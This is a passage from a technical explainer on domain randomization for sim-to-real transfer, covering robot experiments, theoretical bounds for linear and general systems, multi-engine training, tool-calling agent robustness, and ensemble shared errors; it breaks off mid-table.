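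The factor can also vary between situations. In the earlier example of the robot on a floor and a slope, the ensemble standard deviation is about 4 times larger on the slope, while the variance is about 19 times larger. Both measures rank the slope above the floor, but multiplying one penalty by a constant can't reproduce the other. Lu and colleagues saw a similar difference in trained policies. Although the two measures had almost the same rank correlation with error, using the variance as the penalty never gave high returns on the hopper but gave large gains on the half-cheetah.

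Their tuned settings also show that a weight tuned for one task carries over poorly to another. They ran an automated search over the penalty, its weight, the number of models and the length of simulated runs. The search selected the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty for six of 12 datasets, with weights from 0.99 to 37.28, though some of that range reflects the other settings, which changed at the same time. The tuned version averaged 65.2, compared with 34.2 for MOPO in the same code. A simpler version, which used one configuration for every dataset and adjusted λ automatically during training, averaged 49.0. Automatic adjustment therefore recovered about half of the gain without a separate search for each task.

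No weight helps where the members agree on a wrong prediction, because the penalty there is zero.

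## Randomized simulators in robotics

The models in a learned ensemble differ only where their data and training allow it. With a hand-built simulator, the designer can create differences directly by changing its parameters. Domain randomization varies these parameters throughout training, so the policy trains in many slightly different simulators.

### The algorithm

1. Choose which simulator parameters to vary, and a range or probability distribution for each.
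2. At the start of an episode, draw a value for every parameter. Together these values make up one setting, ξ.
3. Run the current policy in the simulator with that setting.
4. After a batch of episodes, update the policy to raise its average return over them.
5. Repeat with new draws until the policy stops improving, then run it on the real robot.

Domain randomization trains a policy to maximize its average return over a chosen distribution of simulator parameters. EPOpt does the same but updates the policy only on the episodes with the lowest returns. If the policy is then used on a real robot without further training, roboticists call this zero-shot transfer.

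Almost every training episode uses a new setting of the simulator's parameters, and a run can include a million episodes, so simulation optimization bias is less of a concern than a parameter distribution that describes the real robot poorly.

Muratore and colleagues note that the custom of drawing parameter values once per episode has no rigorous theoretical justification. But changing some parameters at every step would break the physics. If the cubes in a stack changed size while their positions stayed the same, they would overlap or lose contact. Sensor noise and random pushes can change at every step without this problem.

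### What to vary, and by how much

Two systems illustrate typical ranges. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) trained an arm to push a puck across a table to a target. *SimVLA* (Baik and Lee, 2026) trained a two-armed robot on wheels to do kitchen tasks such as putting a mug in the sink. The SimVLA policy mainly imitates movements generated in randomized kitchens instead of maximizing a return, but the settings are sampled in much the same way.

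| Quantity | Puck pushing, 2017 | Kitchen tasks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object mass | 0.1–0.4 kg | 0.1–0.5 kg |
| Object friction coefficient | 0.1–5 | 0.2–0.6 (static) |
| Mass of the robot's links | 0.25–4 × default | – |
| Damping | 0.2–20 × default (robot joints) | 0–1 (gain for furniture joints) |
| Motor controller gains | 0.5–2 × default | default, standard deviation 10% |
| Height of work surface | 0.73–0.77 m | 0.85 m, standard deviation 3 cm |
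| Extra delay between actions | 1–8 ms on average | – |
| Sensor noise | 5% of each reading's usual variation | – |
| Camera position | – | standard deviation 3 cm |
| Camera angle | – | ±5° |
| Light intensity | – | 0.35–2.8 × default |
| Light color temperature | – | 2,700–9,000 K |

A dash means the paper lists no such range. The kitchen system also varies the layout, surface materials and objects, with 80 kinds of mug and 40 kinds of bowl.

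The shape of the distribution matters as well as its limits. Peng and colleagues scaled each link's mass by a factor between 0.25 and 4, and they drew the logarithm of that factor uniformly, which makes halving a mass as likely as doubling it. If they had drawn the factor itself uniformly, 80% of the links would have been heavier than the default.

The 2017 ranges for the robot itself are much wider, partly because the team did little to calibrate the simulator. The simulated and real arms moved quite differently when given the same commands. Baik and Lee first searched for simulator parameters that reproduced recorded movements of the real robot. This cut the average error in gripper position from 83 to 13 millimetres on movements not used in the search, leaving less error for randomization to cover.

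### One behavior for every setting, or one for each

A policy can cope with an unknown setting by acting in a way that works in every possible setting, or by using memory to work out which setting it is in and adapting. Suppose a robot has to move a puck without knowing the friction of the table. A puck struck so that it starts at speed v slides v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, it slides about 25.5 cm if μ is 0.2 but 8.5 cm if μ is 0.6.

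A policy without memory can avoid the problem by keeping the gripper against the puck and pushing slowly, which works at either friction but takes longer and fails if the target is out of the arm's reach. A policy with memory can strike the puck once, observe how far it slides and adjust the next strike.

Peng and colleagues made their main policy a recurrent network so that it could adapt. The policy never receives the friction or the masses as inputs, because they would be unknown on a real robot. The value function can receive them because it is used only in training, and they make its feedback more useful. The reward is −1 at every step until the puck is within 7 cm of the target. Training took about 100 million simulated steps, or 8 hours on a 100-core cluster.

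The team compared this policy with three others, in the randomized simulator and on the real arm:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory, randomized training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as input, randomized training | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Current state only, randomized training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Current state only, no randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

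Even a policy with no memory succeeded in eight of twelve trials when trained with randomization, compared with none of ten without it, so one robust behavior was enough for most trials of this task. Recurrent memory raised the success rate on the real arm by 22 percentage points, but the evidence for this gain is weaker because, with so few trials, it is only about 1.5 standard errors.

The recurrent policy also coped with a change that the simulator did not model. The researchers attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which reduced its friction and changed how it touched the table. The policy still succeeded 91% of the time.

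They then retrained the recurrent policy several times, each time leaving one quantity out of the randomization:

| Left out of the randomization | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 28 |
| Mass of the robot's links | 64% | 22 |
| Puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| Time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| Sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

The extra delays averaged only 1 to 8 milliseconds on top of a standard 40, but training without them reduced performance by 60 percentage points. The two quantities whose omission did the most damage both change at every step. A policy can't use memory to predict the next random error in a sensor reading, so much of the benefit probably came from learning not to depend on exact timing and measurements. Leaving out friction, which stays the same throughout an episode, also hurt performance, so adaptation may have helped too.

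### From locating blocks to a Rubik's Cube

Randomization had already worked for vision. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network to locate simple objects on a table from a camera image. Every training image came from a crude simulator with random textures, lights, camera positions and irrelevant objects. Most of the images looked nothing like a real table, but the network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. A robot using its estimates picked up the target object from a cluttered table in 38 of 40 attempts.

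Randomizing textures and lights removes cues that hold only in one simulator. If the target is always the same shade of red under the same lamp, a network can learn to look for that shade. When the color changes from image to image, only shape and position remain useful. The network doesn't need memory for this because it can give the right answer without identifying the lighting.

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (OpenAI, 2018) randomized both vision and physics. A five-fingered robot hand had to turn a block in its palm to one target orientation after another until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets. The simulator varied the block's size and mass, friction, motor strength, delays and sensor noise, and applied random forces to the block.

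| Training | How the robot tracked the block | Median targets reached | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | Motion tracking | 13 | 50 |
| All randomizations | Cameras | 11.5 | 46 |
| No randomization | Motion tracking | 0 | 6 |

The main drawback of randomization was the extra computation. OpenAI reported that the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience with all the randomizations, compared with about 3 years to reach similar simulated performance without them. Policies with memory did much better on the real hand than policies without it.

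Choosing the ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error, and a policy may never learn the task if they are too wide from the start. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI automated the choice with automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves. Training starts with a single value for each parameter. In some episodes, the algorithm sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and records how well the policy does there. It widens the range if the average score at that edge rises above an upper threshold and narrows it if the score falls below a lower one.

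A separate program worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the policy only had to carry out the moves. On the real hand, a policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8 successful moves per attempt, and one trained with automatic ranges averaged 3.8. The best policy averaged 26.8, but it had trained for far longer, so it's unclear how much of that gain came from the automatic ranges. That policy solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 face rotations to undo, and in 20% when it took 26, the hardest case.

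The same project also produced direct evidence that the policy adapted to its current setting. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through a simulated run, its moves slowed down and then gradually sped up again, as one would expect if the memory held information about that setting.

None of these experiments shows that the real robot resembled any of the sampled settings. The automatic algorithm widens a range based on how well the policy performs in simulation, without using measurements from the real hand.

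### Do the parameters need to vary at all?

*Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared several transfer methods on a range of real-world tasks. Adding random forces to the simulation worked as well as randomizing its parameters or using a recurrent network that adapts during the run. Random forces are far simpler to set up, because the designer chooses their size instead of a separate range for each mass, friction coefficient and delay.

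This result favors the explanation that the policy learns one robust behavior. When a force changes at random from step to step, there is no lasting setting for memory to identify, so the policy can only learn to recover when the robot ends up somewhere slightly unexpected. A wrong friction coefficient has the same immediate effect of moving the next state away from the predicted one, so a policy that corrects small deviations may cope with friction errors without having trained on different frictions. However, random forces give a policy no practice at telling apart lasting differences that call for different strategies.

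Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, questioned whether a four-legged robot needed randomization. They trained trotting and pacing policies for the Laikago robot in a single simulator with fixed parameters. The policies worked on the real robot without further training, although an earlier project with the same robot model had needed extra adaptation on the hardware.

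To find out why, the researchers changed two of their design choices to match the earlier project more closely. In one version, the policy no longer received an estimate of the body's velocity. In the other, the motors followed their target positions four times as stiffly. Both versions failed on the real robot, and retraining them with randomized mass, inertia, motor gain and delay did not fix this. Without the velocity estimate, the robot often fell sideways. With stiff motors, it moved rigidly and sometimes kicked backward when a foot touched the ground later than expected.

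The softer motors probably made the policy less sensitive to the simulator's errors. A soft motor lags well behind its target position, so when a foot lands early or late, the force on it is limited and it gives way. A stiff motor keeps pushing toward the planned position even when the ground isn't where the simulator predicted. Randomizing mass and delay doesn't remove that sensitivity, and it can't supply a velocity measurement that the policy lacks.

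Randomization also reduced performance in some tests. For the pacing policy without velocity feedback, it cut the extra mass the robot could carry in simulation from 18 to 9 kilograms, even though mass was among the randomized parameters. With the standard design, it reduced the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. It clearly improved tolerance of delays. Policies trained without randomization failed at delays above 17 milliseconds, while a policy trained only on random delays of up to 20 milliseconds could handle 32, both in simulation and on the robot. The real system's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so the extra tolerance was of little use.

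Xie and colleagues conclude that designers should randomize only the parameters that cause significant errors. This fits the puck experiment fairly well, since the Fetch arm's simulator was poorly calibrated and the policy depended heavily on randomized timing. The Laikago's body mass, by contrast, was probably within 5% of the simulated value. Xie and colleagues caution that running and jumping may widen the gap between simulation and reality. Other robots have needed randomized delays or better motor models.

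### Factor-by-factor tests with vision-language-action models

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations, which simulation can supply cheaply. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 trials on a real robot to test what randomization contributes to such a model.

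The model trained on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks, with different factors randomized in different versions. The simulated tests used changes that the model had not trained on. The real tests varied the background, lighting, objects, distractors and positions.

| Randomized in training | Simulated tests, average | Real tests, average | Real: stacking bowls | Real: hitting a block with a hammer |
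|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% | 7.2% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Irrelevant objects | 21.8% | 8.4% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| Lighting | 26.0% | 12.9% | 31.5% | 4.6% |
| Background textures | 27.4% | 15.4% | 40.4% | 2.7% |
| Camera position | 32.6% | 20.8% | 42.3% | 4.6% |
| Table height | 38.6% | 26.6% | 49.6% | 6.5% |
| All five | 52.8% | 37.8% | 63.1% | 11.5% |

Varying the table height by at most 3 cm and moving the camera by at most 1 cm each improved average real performance more than any change in appearance did. When the camera and table are fixed, a given point in the image always requires the same reach, so a model can memorize that reach. Moving the camera or the table prevents this. The model with all five randomizations still failed in most real trials, and it almost always failed with the hammer.

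Jin and colleagues also compared drawing new values once per episode with drawing them for every camera frame. Redrawing at every frame raised average real-world success from 20.8% to 26.7% for camera position and from 15.4% to 21.0% for backgrounds, but it made little difference for lighting. They did not try this with table height, where constant changes would have disrupted the task. The model cannot identify and adapt to a background that changes at every frame, so the gain for backgrounds must come from learning to ignore them.

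The study provides little evidence about randomizing physics, because none of the five factors was a mass, friction coefficient or delay. In a separate test, the team trained the model with almost no friction and with gravity at 0.05 m/s² instead of 9.81. Restoring realistic physics improved real performance less than improving image quality did. Errors in physics may matter less here because the model copied demonstrations of fairly slow tasks. More realistic images helped up to medium quality and only slightly beyond it. Tobin and colleagues had managed with crude images, but their network only had to locate objects, which is easier than controlling two arms.

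Reinforcement learning in an unrandomized simulator also raised average real success, from 5.6% to 33.4%, starting from a slightly different version of the model. Randomizing the simulator during this stage raised it further to 42.8%. An optimizer can exploit the errors of a single simulator, but here the benefit of practice was evidently much larger than any harm from such exploitation. Imitation shows a model mostly successful movements, while trial and error also exposes it to the results of its own mistakes.

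Baik and Lee tested a full system whose policy trained on about 200,000 simulated trajectories. The policy completed an average of 54.4% of the steps in its real kitchen tasks, beating a leading model fine-tuned on 50 real demonstrations per task. With 200 demonstrations, the fine-tuned model reached 67.8% in the kitchen where people had recorded them, but only 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home. The simulation-trained policy performed consistently across all three places. The researchers did not test the randomized factors separately, and they also used calibration, questions about simulated scenes and the policy's own simulated attempts, so the results can't be attributed to randomization alone.

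### Software agents that call tools

The same method is now used outside robotics. A tool-calling agent is a language model that answers a request by choosing a software function and filling in its inputs. Developers usually train and test such agents with clear requests and reliable tools, but real users make typos and real services fail. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats this difference as a sim-to-real gap.

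They took 199 test requests and altered them in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure. The changes fall into four groups, which correspond loosely to what a robotics simulator might vary:

- noisy text, such as typos and reworded descriptions
- confusing choices, such as two tools with the same name
- misleading information about a tool's cost or speed
- failures while a tool runs, such as timeouts and refused access

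For training, they took an existing recipe for a model with 3 billion parameters and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with altered ones. The altered examples covered the first three groups but never included a tool that failed while running. The table compares accuracy on clean requests with the number of percentage points that each group of changes took away:

| | Clean training | Randomized training |
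|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean requests | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Loss from noisy text | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Loss from confusing choices | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Loss from misleading information | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Loss from failures while running | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Randomized training left clean accuracy about the same and helped most with misleading information. It did not help with confusing choices, even though the training examples included them. The improvement on running failures is more surprising because the model had never trained on them.

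Zhou and colleagues attribute that improvement to persistence. In these tests, the first tool call always fails, and the model gets another turn. Compared with clean training, randomized training reduced the cases where the model made no second call from 380 to about 240, but increased the cases where it made a wrong call from 428 to about 462. The model had learned to retry, which is useful for many kinds of failure but also produces more wrong calls, and in a deployed system a wrong call could do more harm than no call.

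A second experiment measured how far the benefit extends to problems missing from training. A model trained only on noisy text and confusing choices reached 23.0% accuracy when tested with misleading information, compared with 18.8% after clean training and 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included misleading information. Training on the other problems therefore gave a little over a third of the benefit of including misleading information. All these results come from single-turn requests and a small model, and the reported uncertainty covers the choice of test requests but not differences between training runs.

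## What the randomized range must contain

The tool-calling model gained most when its training included the kind of problem it would later face. A designer who makes every range very wide to guarantee this risks training a policy that does worse in each setting, or never learns the task, because it has to cope with more settings.

### Too narrow and too wide

A system with one unknown number shows both dangers. Suppose a deviation x from the target becomes ax + u, plus some noise, one step later, and the controller applies the correction u = −kx. Each step then multiplies the deviation by a − k, so it dies out only if a − k lies between −1 and 1. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the true a is 1.05 but the designer estimates 1.01. The example penalizes control effort heavily, so the best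 correction for the estimate is small, with k = 0.0424. The deviation shrinks by about 3% per step in the model, but in the real system it grows by 0.8% per step and doubles about every 90 steps.

Training on values of a from 0.96 to 1.06 would prevent this. An unstable system has infinite cost, so the average cost over the range is infinite unless k is above 0.06, and a controller that stabilizes the whole range also stabilizes the real system. Averaging works better here than it did for the five models and three plans, where one falsely high score was enough to make plan A win, because model errors here can make a controller look better only by a limited amount, while a failure adds unlimited cost.

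Widening the range further soon degrades performance. For values from 0.3 to 1.8, k has to exceed 0.8, and the real system's control cost is then more than six times what it would be with the best k. For values from 0 to 2.1, no k works for the whole range, because a − k can't stay between −1 and 1 for values more than 2 apart. Only a controller that learned a as it ran could handle that range. In other tasks, the compromise can be a conservative controller. For example, randomized training lowered the Laikago robot's top trotting speed.

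### Searching the range for useful settings

Even a well-chosen range contains settings that teach the policy little. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, replaced uniform sampling with a search for settings that currently give the policy trouble:

1. Several small networks propose simulator settings within the allowed range.
2. The current policy runs in each proposed setting and in the simulator's default setting.
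3. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell from a run whether it came from a proposed setting or the default.
4. The proposing networks earn a reward when the discriminator can tell the difference, and an extra term keeps their proposals varied.
5. The policy trains on the runs in the proposed settings.

The method treats unusual behavior as a sign of difficulty. Once the policy handles a setting as well as the default, the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart, and the search moves to other settings. The method works inside a fixed range, unlike OpenAI's automatic domain randomization. Neither method needs data from the real robot.

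In LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to land softly, Mehta and colleagues varied the strength of the main engine from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. Weak engines make landing harder. A policy trained on strengths sampled uniformly from the whole range failed at the low end, while one trained only on strengths from 8 to 11, a quarter of the range, did well throughout. The active search came close to this result without knowing in advance which settings were hard. It sampled engine strengths almost evenly for 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the policy had mastered them, and finally moved to weak ones.

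An earlier attempt had used strengths from 6 to 20. Below about 8, the lander almost always hits the ground too fast, whatever the policy does. The search concentrated on these settings, and the resulting policies were useless. Uniform sampling would have spent only about a seventh of its episodes there, so searching for difficult settings can make an overly wide range more harmful. Mehta and colleagues see a benefit, because the lopsided sampling revealed the bad range before anyone tried the policy on a robot.

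They also tested two small robot arms, changing the motor torque on one and the friction of a puck on the other. Each method supplied five policies, and each policy tried 25 random goals in every condition. Policies from the active search did at least as well as those from uniform sampling, and their results varied less.

### Measuring the system instead of widening the range

Time on the real robot can narrow the range by showing which settings are plausible. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) compared the value of such measurements with that of a wider range. A second simulator with hidden parameters stood in for the real system, a pendulum with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5. The designer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. The researchers varied the number of measurement runs, each made with random torques and a noisy speed sensor,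 and the width of the band around the resulting estimate. They trained ten policies for every combination. Returns are negative, and higher is better:

| Settings used in training | Measurement runs | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Initial guess only | 0 | −771 |
| Initial guess ± 50% | 0 | −764 |
| All values from 0.3 to 3.0 | 0 | −749 |
| Estimate only | 5 | about −420 |
| Estimate only | 10 | −344 |
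| Estimate only | 50 | −337 |

The range from 0.3 to 3.0 contains the true values, but it gave almost the same return as the wrong guess. Once the researchers had any measurements, widening the band never helped, and a band of ±50% lowered the return by 165 to 198.

After 50 runs, the estimate was still 0.64 from the true values on average, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess, so the best policies had trained at a single setting that differed from the real one. In this experiment, containing the true values was neither necessary nor sufficient for a range to produce a good policy.

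Part of the explanation is that the wide range was extreme. The acceleration from a given torque is inversely proportional to mass times length squared, which varies by a factor of 1,000 when both parameters run from 0.3 to 3.0. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge that 75,000 training steps may have been too few for such a varied task. They also don't describe giving their policy a memory, which would have let it adapt to the pendulum it was controlling. After they moved the true values further from the guess, to 2.5 and 2.0, a wider band did help when there were no measurements.

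One recommendation is to measure what can be measured and randomize what remains uncertain. Several methods combine the two by fitting the randomized range to real data. For example, SimOpt updates the range after runs on the real robot, and DROPO fits it to a small recorded dataset.

### Why a policy may need memory

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 100 trips from a junction. On each trip it takes the left or right corridor and then returns. One corridor leads to the depot, where a delivery earns a reward of 1, and the other is a dead end. The simulator has two settings, one with the depot on the left and one with it on the right.

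| Policy | Deliveries, depot on left | Deliveries, depot on right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Choose at random each time | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Try left, then repeat whatever worked | 100 | 99 | 99.5 |

The junction looks the same on every trip, so a policy without memory can only go left with some fixed probability p. It averages 100p deliveries in one setting and 100(1 − p) in the other, so its overall average is 50 whatever p is. Training on both settings can't improve that average. A policy with memory wastes at most one trip.

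Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, generalize this example. They define the gap of a policy π as

Gap(π) = (best possible return in reality) − (return of π in reality).

Their theorems concern the policy with the highest average return over all the simulator's settings, each equally likely, when it can use its whole history. They assume that training finds this policy and that one of the settings matches reality exactly, though nobody knows which. They also assume that in every setting the robot can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. An episode has H steps with a reward of at most 1 each, so the worst possible gap is H. Up to a constant factor, the gap is then at most:

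| Simulator settings | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| M settings, clearly distinct | D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| M settings, possibly very similar | D √(M³ H log(MH)) |
| A continuous range | D √(d H log(HN)) / ν + Lε |

In the top row, S is the number of states. "Clearly distinct" means that for any two settings, the transition probabilities for some state and action differ by at least δ in total. The policy can go to that state, find out which setting it is in and then act accordingly. What it loses by finding out hardly grows with the length of the episode, just as the warehouse robot loses one delivery whether it makes a hundred trips or a million.

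If the settings may be very similar, the policy might never identify the real one, but confusing two similar settings reduces the reward only slightly at each step. The bound then grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can avoid a gap on the order of √(DMH) in the worst case.

The factors of M come partly from averaging. Suppose some policy with memory loses at most C in each of the M settings. The randomized policy's average return is at least as high as that policy's, so its losses over all the settings add up to at most MC. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in the real setting is also at most MC. It may do well in every other setting and have all its losses in the real one.

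For a continuous range, ν is the probability that a random draw lands within a distance ε of reality, and L limits how fast the policy's return changes with that distance. The quantities d and N measure the complexity of the range. Dividing by ν makes the bound larger for wider ranges. With ten independent parameters, doubling every range makes a draw near reality 1,024 times less likely and raises the first term of the bound by at least the same factor. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual loss may be far smaller. If no setting near reality is ever drawn, ν is zero and the bound is infinite.

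The condition on D excludes irreversible mistakes, and Chen and colleagues show that without it the gap can grow in proportion to H. Hardware can easily violate this condition. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a controller in one noiseless simulator to swing a pendulum upright on a moving cart. On the real cart, the controller flipped the motor voltage between nearly −10 and +10 volts in less than 0.05 seconds. The cart slipped, and a plastic wheel broke within about two seconds. Even a policy with memory could not have recovered from the broken wheel. The researchers succeeded after they smoothed the control signal and trained with randomized parameters, gradually widening the ranges.

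### Sharper results for linear systems

Xu and Tran write that every bound they know of for domain randomization requires a finite set of actions, whereas a motor's voltage is continuous. Results for linear systems are an exception. In a linear system, the next state is Ax + Bu plus noise, where x is the current state, u is the control, and A and B are matrices. The one-number example is the simplest such system.

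Fujinami and colleagues used this setting to work out how the range should depend on the data. They estimated A and B from N experiments and randomized uniformly over an ellipsoid of plausible values around the estimate. The ellipsoid contains the true values with high probability and shrinks as data accumulate. With enough data, the resulting controller's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by an amount proportional to 1/N. Apart from a constant factor, no method can do better as N grows.

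Designing for the worst system in the same ellipsoid also gives an excess cost proportional to 1/N, but with a larger bound than randomization. If errors in three unknown parameters add 10, 1 and 1 to the cost, the bound for randomization depends on their sum, 12, while the bound for worst-case design depends on three times the largest, 30. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that the excess cost itself, and not just the bound, is larger for worst-case design, but they have not proved it.

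The main reason to randomize is to protect against a poor estimate when data are scarce. In simulations of a system with three state variables, both randomization and worst-case design stabilized the system with less data than a controller designed as if the estimate were exact, but the researchers could prove such an advantage only for worst-case design. For randomization, they could not rule out a controller that does well over most of a wide range and very badly near the true system. The same weakness produces the factor of M in Chen and colleagues' bounds.

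Finding the best controller for a given range is a separate difficulty. Training usually improves a controller in small steps, so it could stop at one that is far from the best but that no small change improves. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, proved that this can't happen for a fixed sample of linear systems if the systems are similar enough and the starting controller is good enough. To find such a starting controller, they first discount future costs so heavily that even doing nothing has a finite cost, then reduce the discounting in stages while improving the controller.

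In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) extended the proof to training that draws new systems at every step, which is closer to how roboticists randomize. They tested it on a linear model of a pole on a cart, with pole lengths from 0.2 to 0.8 metres. Over 1,000 trials, drawing eight new systems per step took 22% longer than reusing the same eight, but gave better and more consistent controllers, as one would expect from simulation optimization bias.

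"Similar enough" is an extremely strict condition in both proofs. For the one-number system with a near 1.05 and equal weights on deviation and effort, the 2025 condition allows the sampled values of a to differ by about 0.0000001, and the 2026 condition allows a difference of less than 0.000001. The range from 0.96 to 1.06 is far too wide for either. Nguyen-Le and Matni call their condition "very restrictive", and the good results on the cart show that training can work well even when the condition isn't met.

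### When no setting matches reality

Fujinami and colleagues assume that the randomized range contains the true system. They note that practitioners value domain randomization largely because it seems to work even when this assumption is false, and they leave that case open.

Giving the simulator the right mass or friction removes some mismatches, but structural errors remain at every setting because the equations are wrong or incomplete. For example, the simulator may leave out the play between gears or use the wrong rule for what happens when a foot hits the ground.

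Memory may help little against a structural error. Suppose the depot in the warehouse moves from the left corridor to the right after 50 trips, a change that neither setting of the simulator allows. In training, the policy learned to locate the depot on its first trip and never needed to check again. If it keeps going left, it makes 50 deliveries, no more than a policy that chooses at random.

Training in several physics engines is one way to vary the simulator's structure as well as its parameters. A physics engine is the program that calculates how bodies move and collide, and each engine resolves contacts and advances time in its own way. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy for a humanoid robot in up to three engines at once: IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis. Software gives the engines the same description of the robot, sends them the policy's actions and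 converts their results to a common format. A training iteration with all three took 5.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 for the slowest engine alone.

The policies had to imitate recorded human motions, and an attempt failed if the average error in body position ever exceeded half a metre. The researchers then tested the policies in MuJoCo, a fourth engine not used in training. On one motion, policies trained in a single engine with randomized parameters succeeded 10% of the time. Training in IsaacGym and IsaacSim together also gave 10%, but adding Genesis raised success to 100%.

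The averages over all 14 motions are much less dramatic. These policies trained without randomized parameters, and the table shows three tests in engines that they had not trained in:

| Test engine | Training engines | Best policy from one of them | Policy trained in all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | IsaacSim, Genesis | 14.3% | 40.0% |
| IsaacSim | IsaacGym, Genesis | 72.1% | 82.9% |
| MuJoCo | IsaacGym, IsaacSim, Genesis | 50.0% | 56.4% |

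Lei and colleagues emphasize a gain of 52.8 percentage points in MuJoCo over training in IsaacSim alone, which had a success rate of only 3.6%. The gain over training in IsaacGym alone was 6.4 points. Training in more engines did not always help. Policies trained in both IsaacSim and Genesis succeeded in 10.0% of MuJoCo tests, slightly less than the 12.1% for Genesis alone.

The results do show that a policy can depend heavily on the engine it was trained in. The policy trained in Genesis succeeded every time there but only 4.3% of the time in IsaacGym. Training in one engine after another did not work as well as training in all of them together, because the policy tended to lose what it had learned in the earlier ones.

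Lei and colleagues also ran policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, after training them in several engines with randomized parameters. They report that every deployment succeeded without further training. They don't give the number of trials or the tracking errors, and they don't compare these policies with one trained in a single engine, so the hardware tests don't show whether the extra engines helped.

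### What PolySim's theorem assumes

Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that using several engines leaves a smaller sim-to-real gap than using any one of them. They measure an engine's error as the largest distance between its predictions and reality across all situations. The proof assumes that some mixture, which picks an engine at random at every step with fixed probabilities, is closer to reality than any single engine.

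That assumption fails if all the engines err in the same direction. Suppose a robot's foot really slides 10 mm, and three engines predict 12, 14 and 17 mm. An equal mixture is off by 4.3 mm on average. The best mixture puts all its weight on the first engine and is off by 2 mm, so mixing is no better than using that engine alone. The engines may well share such errors, since PolySim deliberately gives them the same masses, friction and motor settings.

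Mixing two engines doesn't necessarily cancel errors in opposite directions. Suppose the real foot slides 10 mm, and one engine predicts 7 mm and the other 13. An even mixture predicts 7 half the time and 13 half the time, but never 10. By the distance that the proof uses, it is still off by 3 mm, the same as each engine. Mixing would help if the real foot sometimes slid 7 mm and sometimes 13, or if the engines were wrong in different places. If one engine is off by 4 mm on carpet and correct on tile, and the other is the reverse, an even mixture is off by 2 mm on both surfaces, which halves the largest error.

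The proof also uses the best possible probabilities, which the designer could find only by knowing how the real robot behaves. In practice, the probabilities depend on how many simulated robots each engine runs.

Training also differs from the theorem in that each simulated robot stays in one engine rather than switching between steps. This makes one engine's errors easier to exploit, as Kurutach and colleagues found with learned models. A policy with memory could even learn to recognize each engine and exploit that engine's errors. Being able to tell settings apart protects the policy in Chen and colleagues' theorems because one of their settings is reality, but when none is, it can help the policy exploit every engine it trains in.

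## Why agreement cannot reveal an error that every model shares

Three physics engines that all predict too much sliding can agree closely about a robot's foot and still be wrong. To see what a set of models can do about such an error, it helps to split the score that member j gives a plan into three parts:

score from member j = true return + c + uⱼ.

The shared error c is the error that would remain in the average score if the builder kept adding members made in the same way. The member-specific error uⱼ is the rest of member j's error, and it averages to zero over many members. Both errors usually change from plan to plan.

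The errors that ensemble members share depend on how the members are built. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that when networks are trained on one dataset from different random starts, the spread of their predictions reflects only the uncertainty due to those starts. It leaves out how the predictions would change with a fresh dataset, as well as bias, the systematic error that remains on average over datasets and starts. In a test with a known function, an ensemble failed to learn a rapidly varying stretch, yet its members agreed closely there. Training the members on bootstrap samples did not fully solve the problem. The researchers advise users to treat the spread as a lower bound on the uncertainty and to check for bias separately on held-out data.

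In the same test, the networks modeled their systematic error as noise, although the data there contained almost no noise. This gives some support to MOPO's use of predicted noise as a penalty, since predicted noise can respond to an error that all the members share, but only where recorded outcomes expose the error.

### What each scoring rule does with a shared error

Suppose five models score two plans, with member-specific errors of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for both:

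| | Sound plan | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
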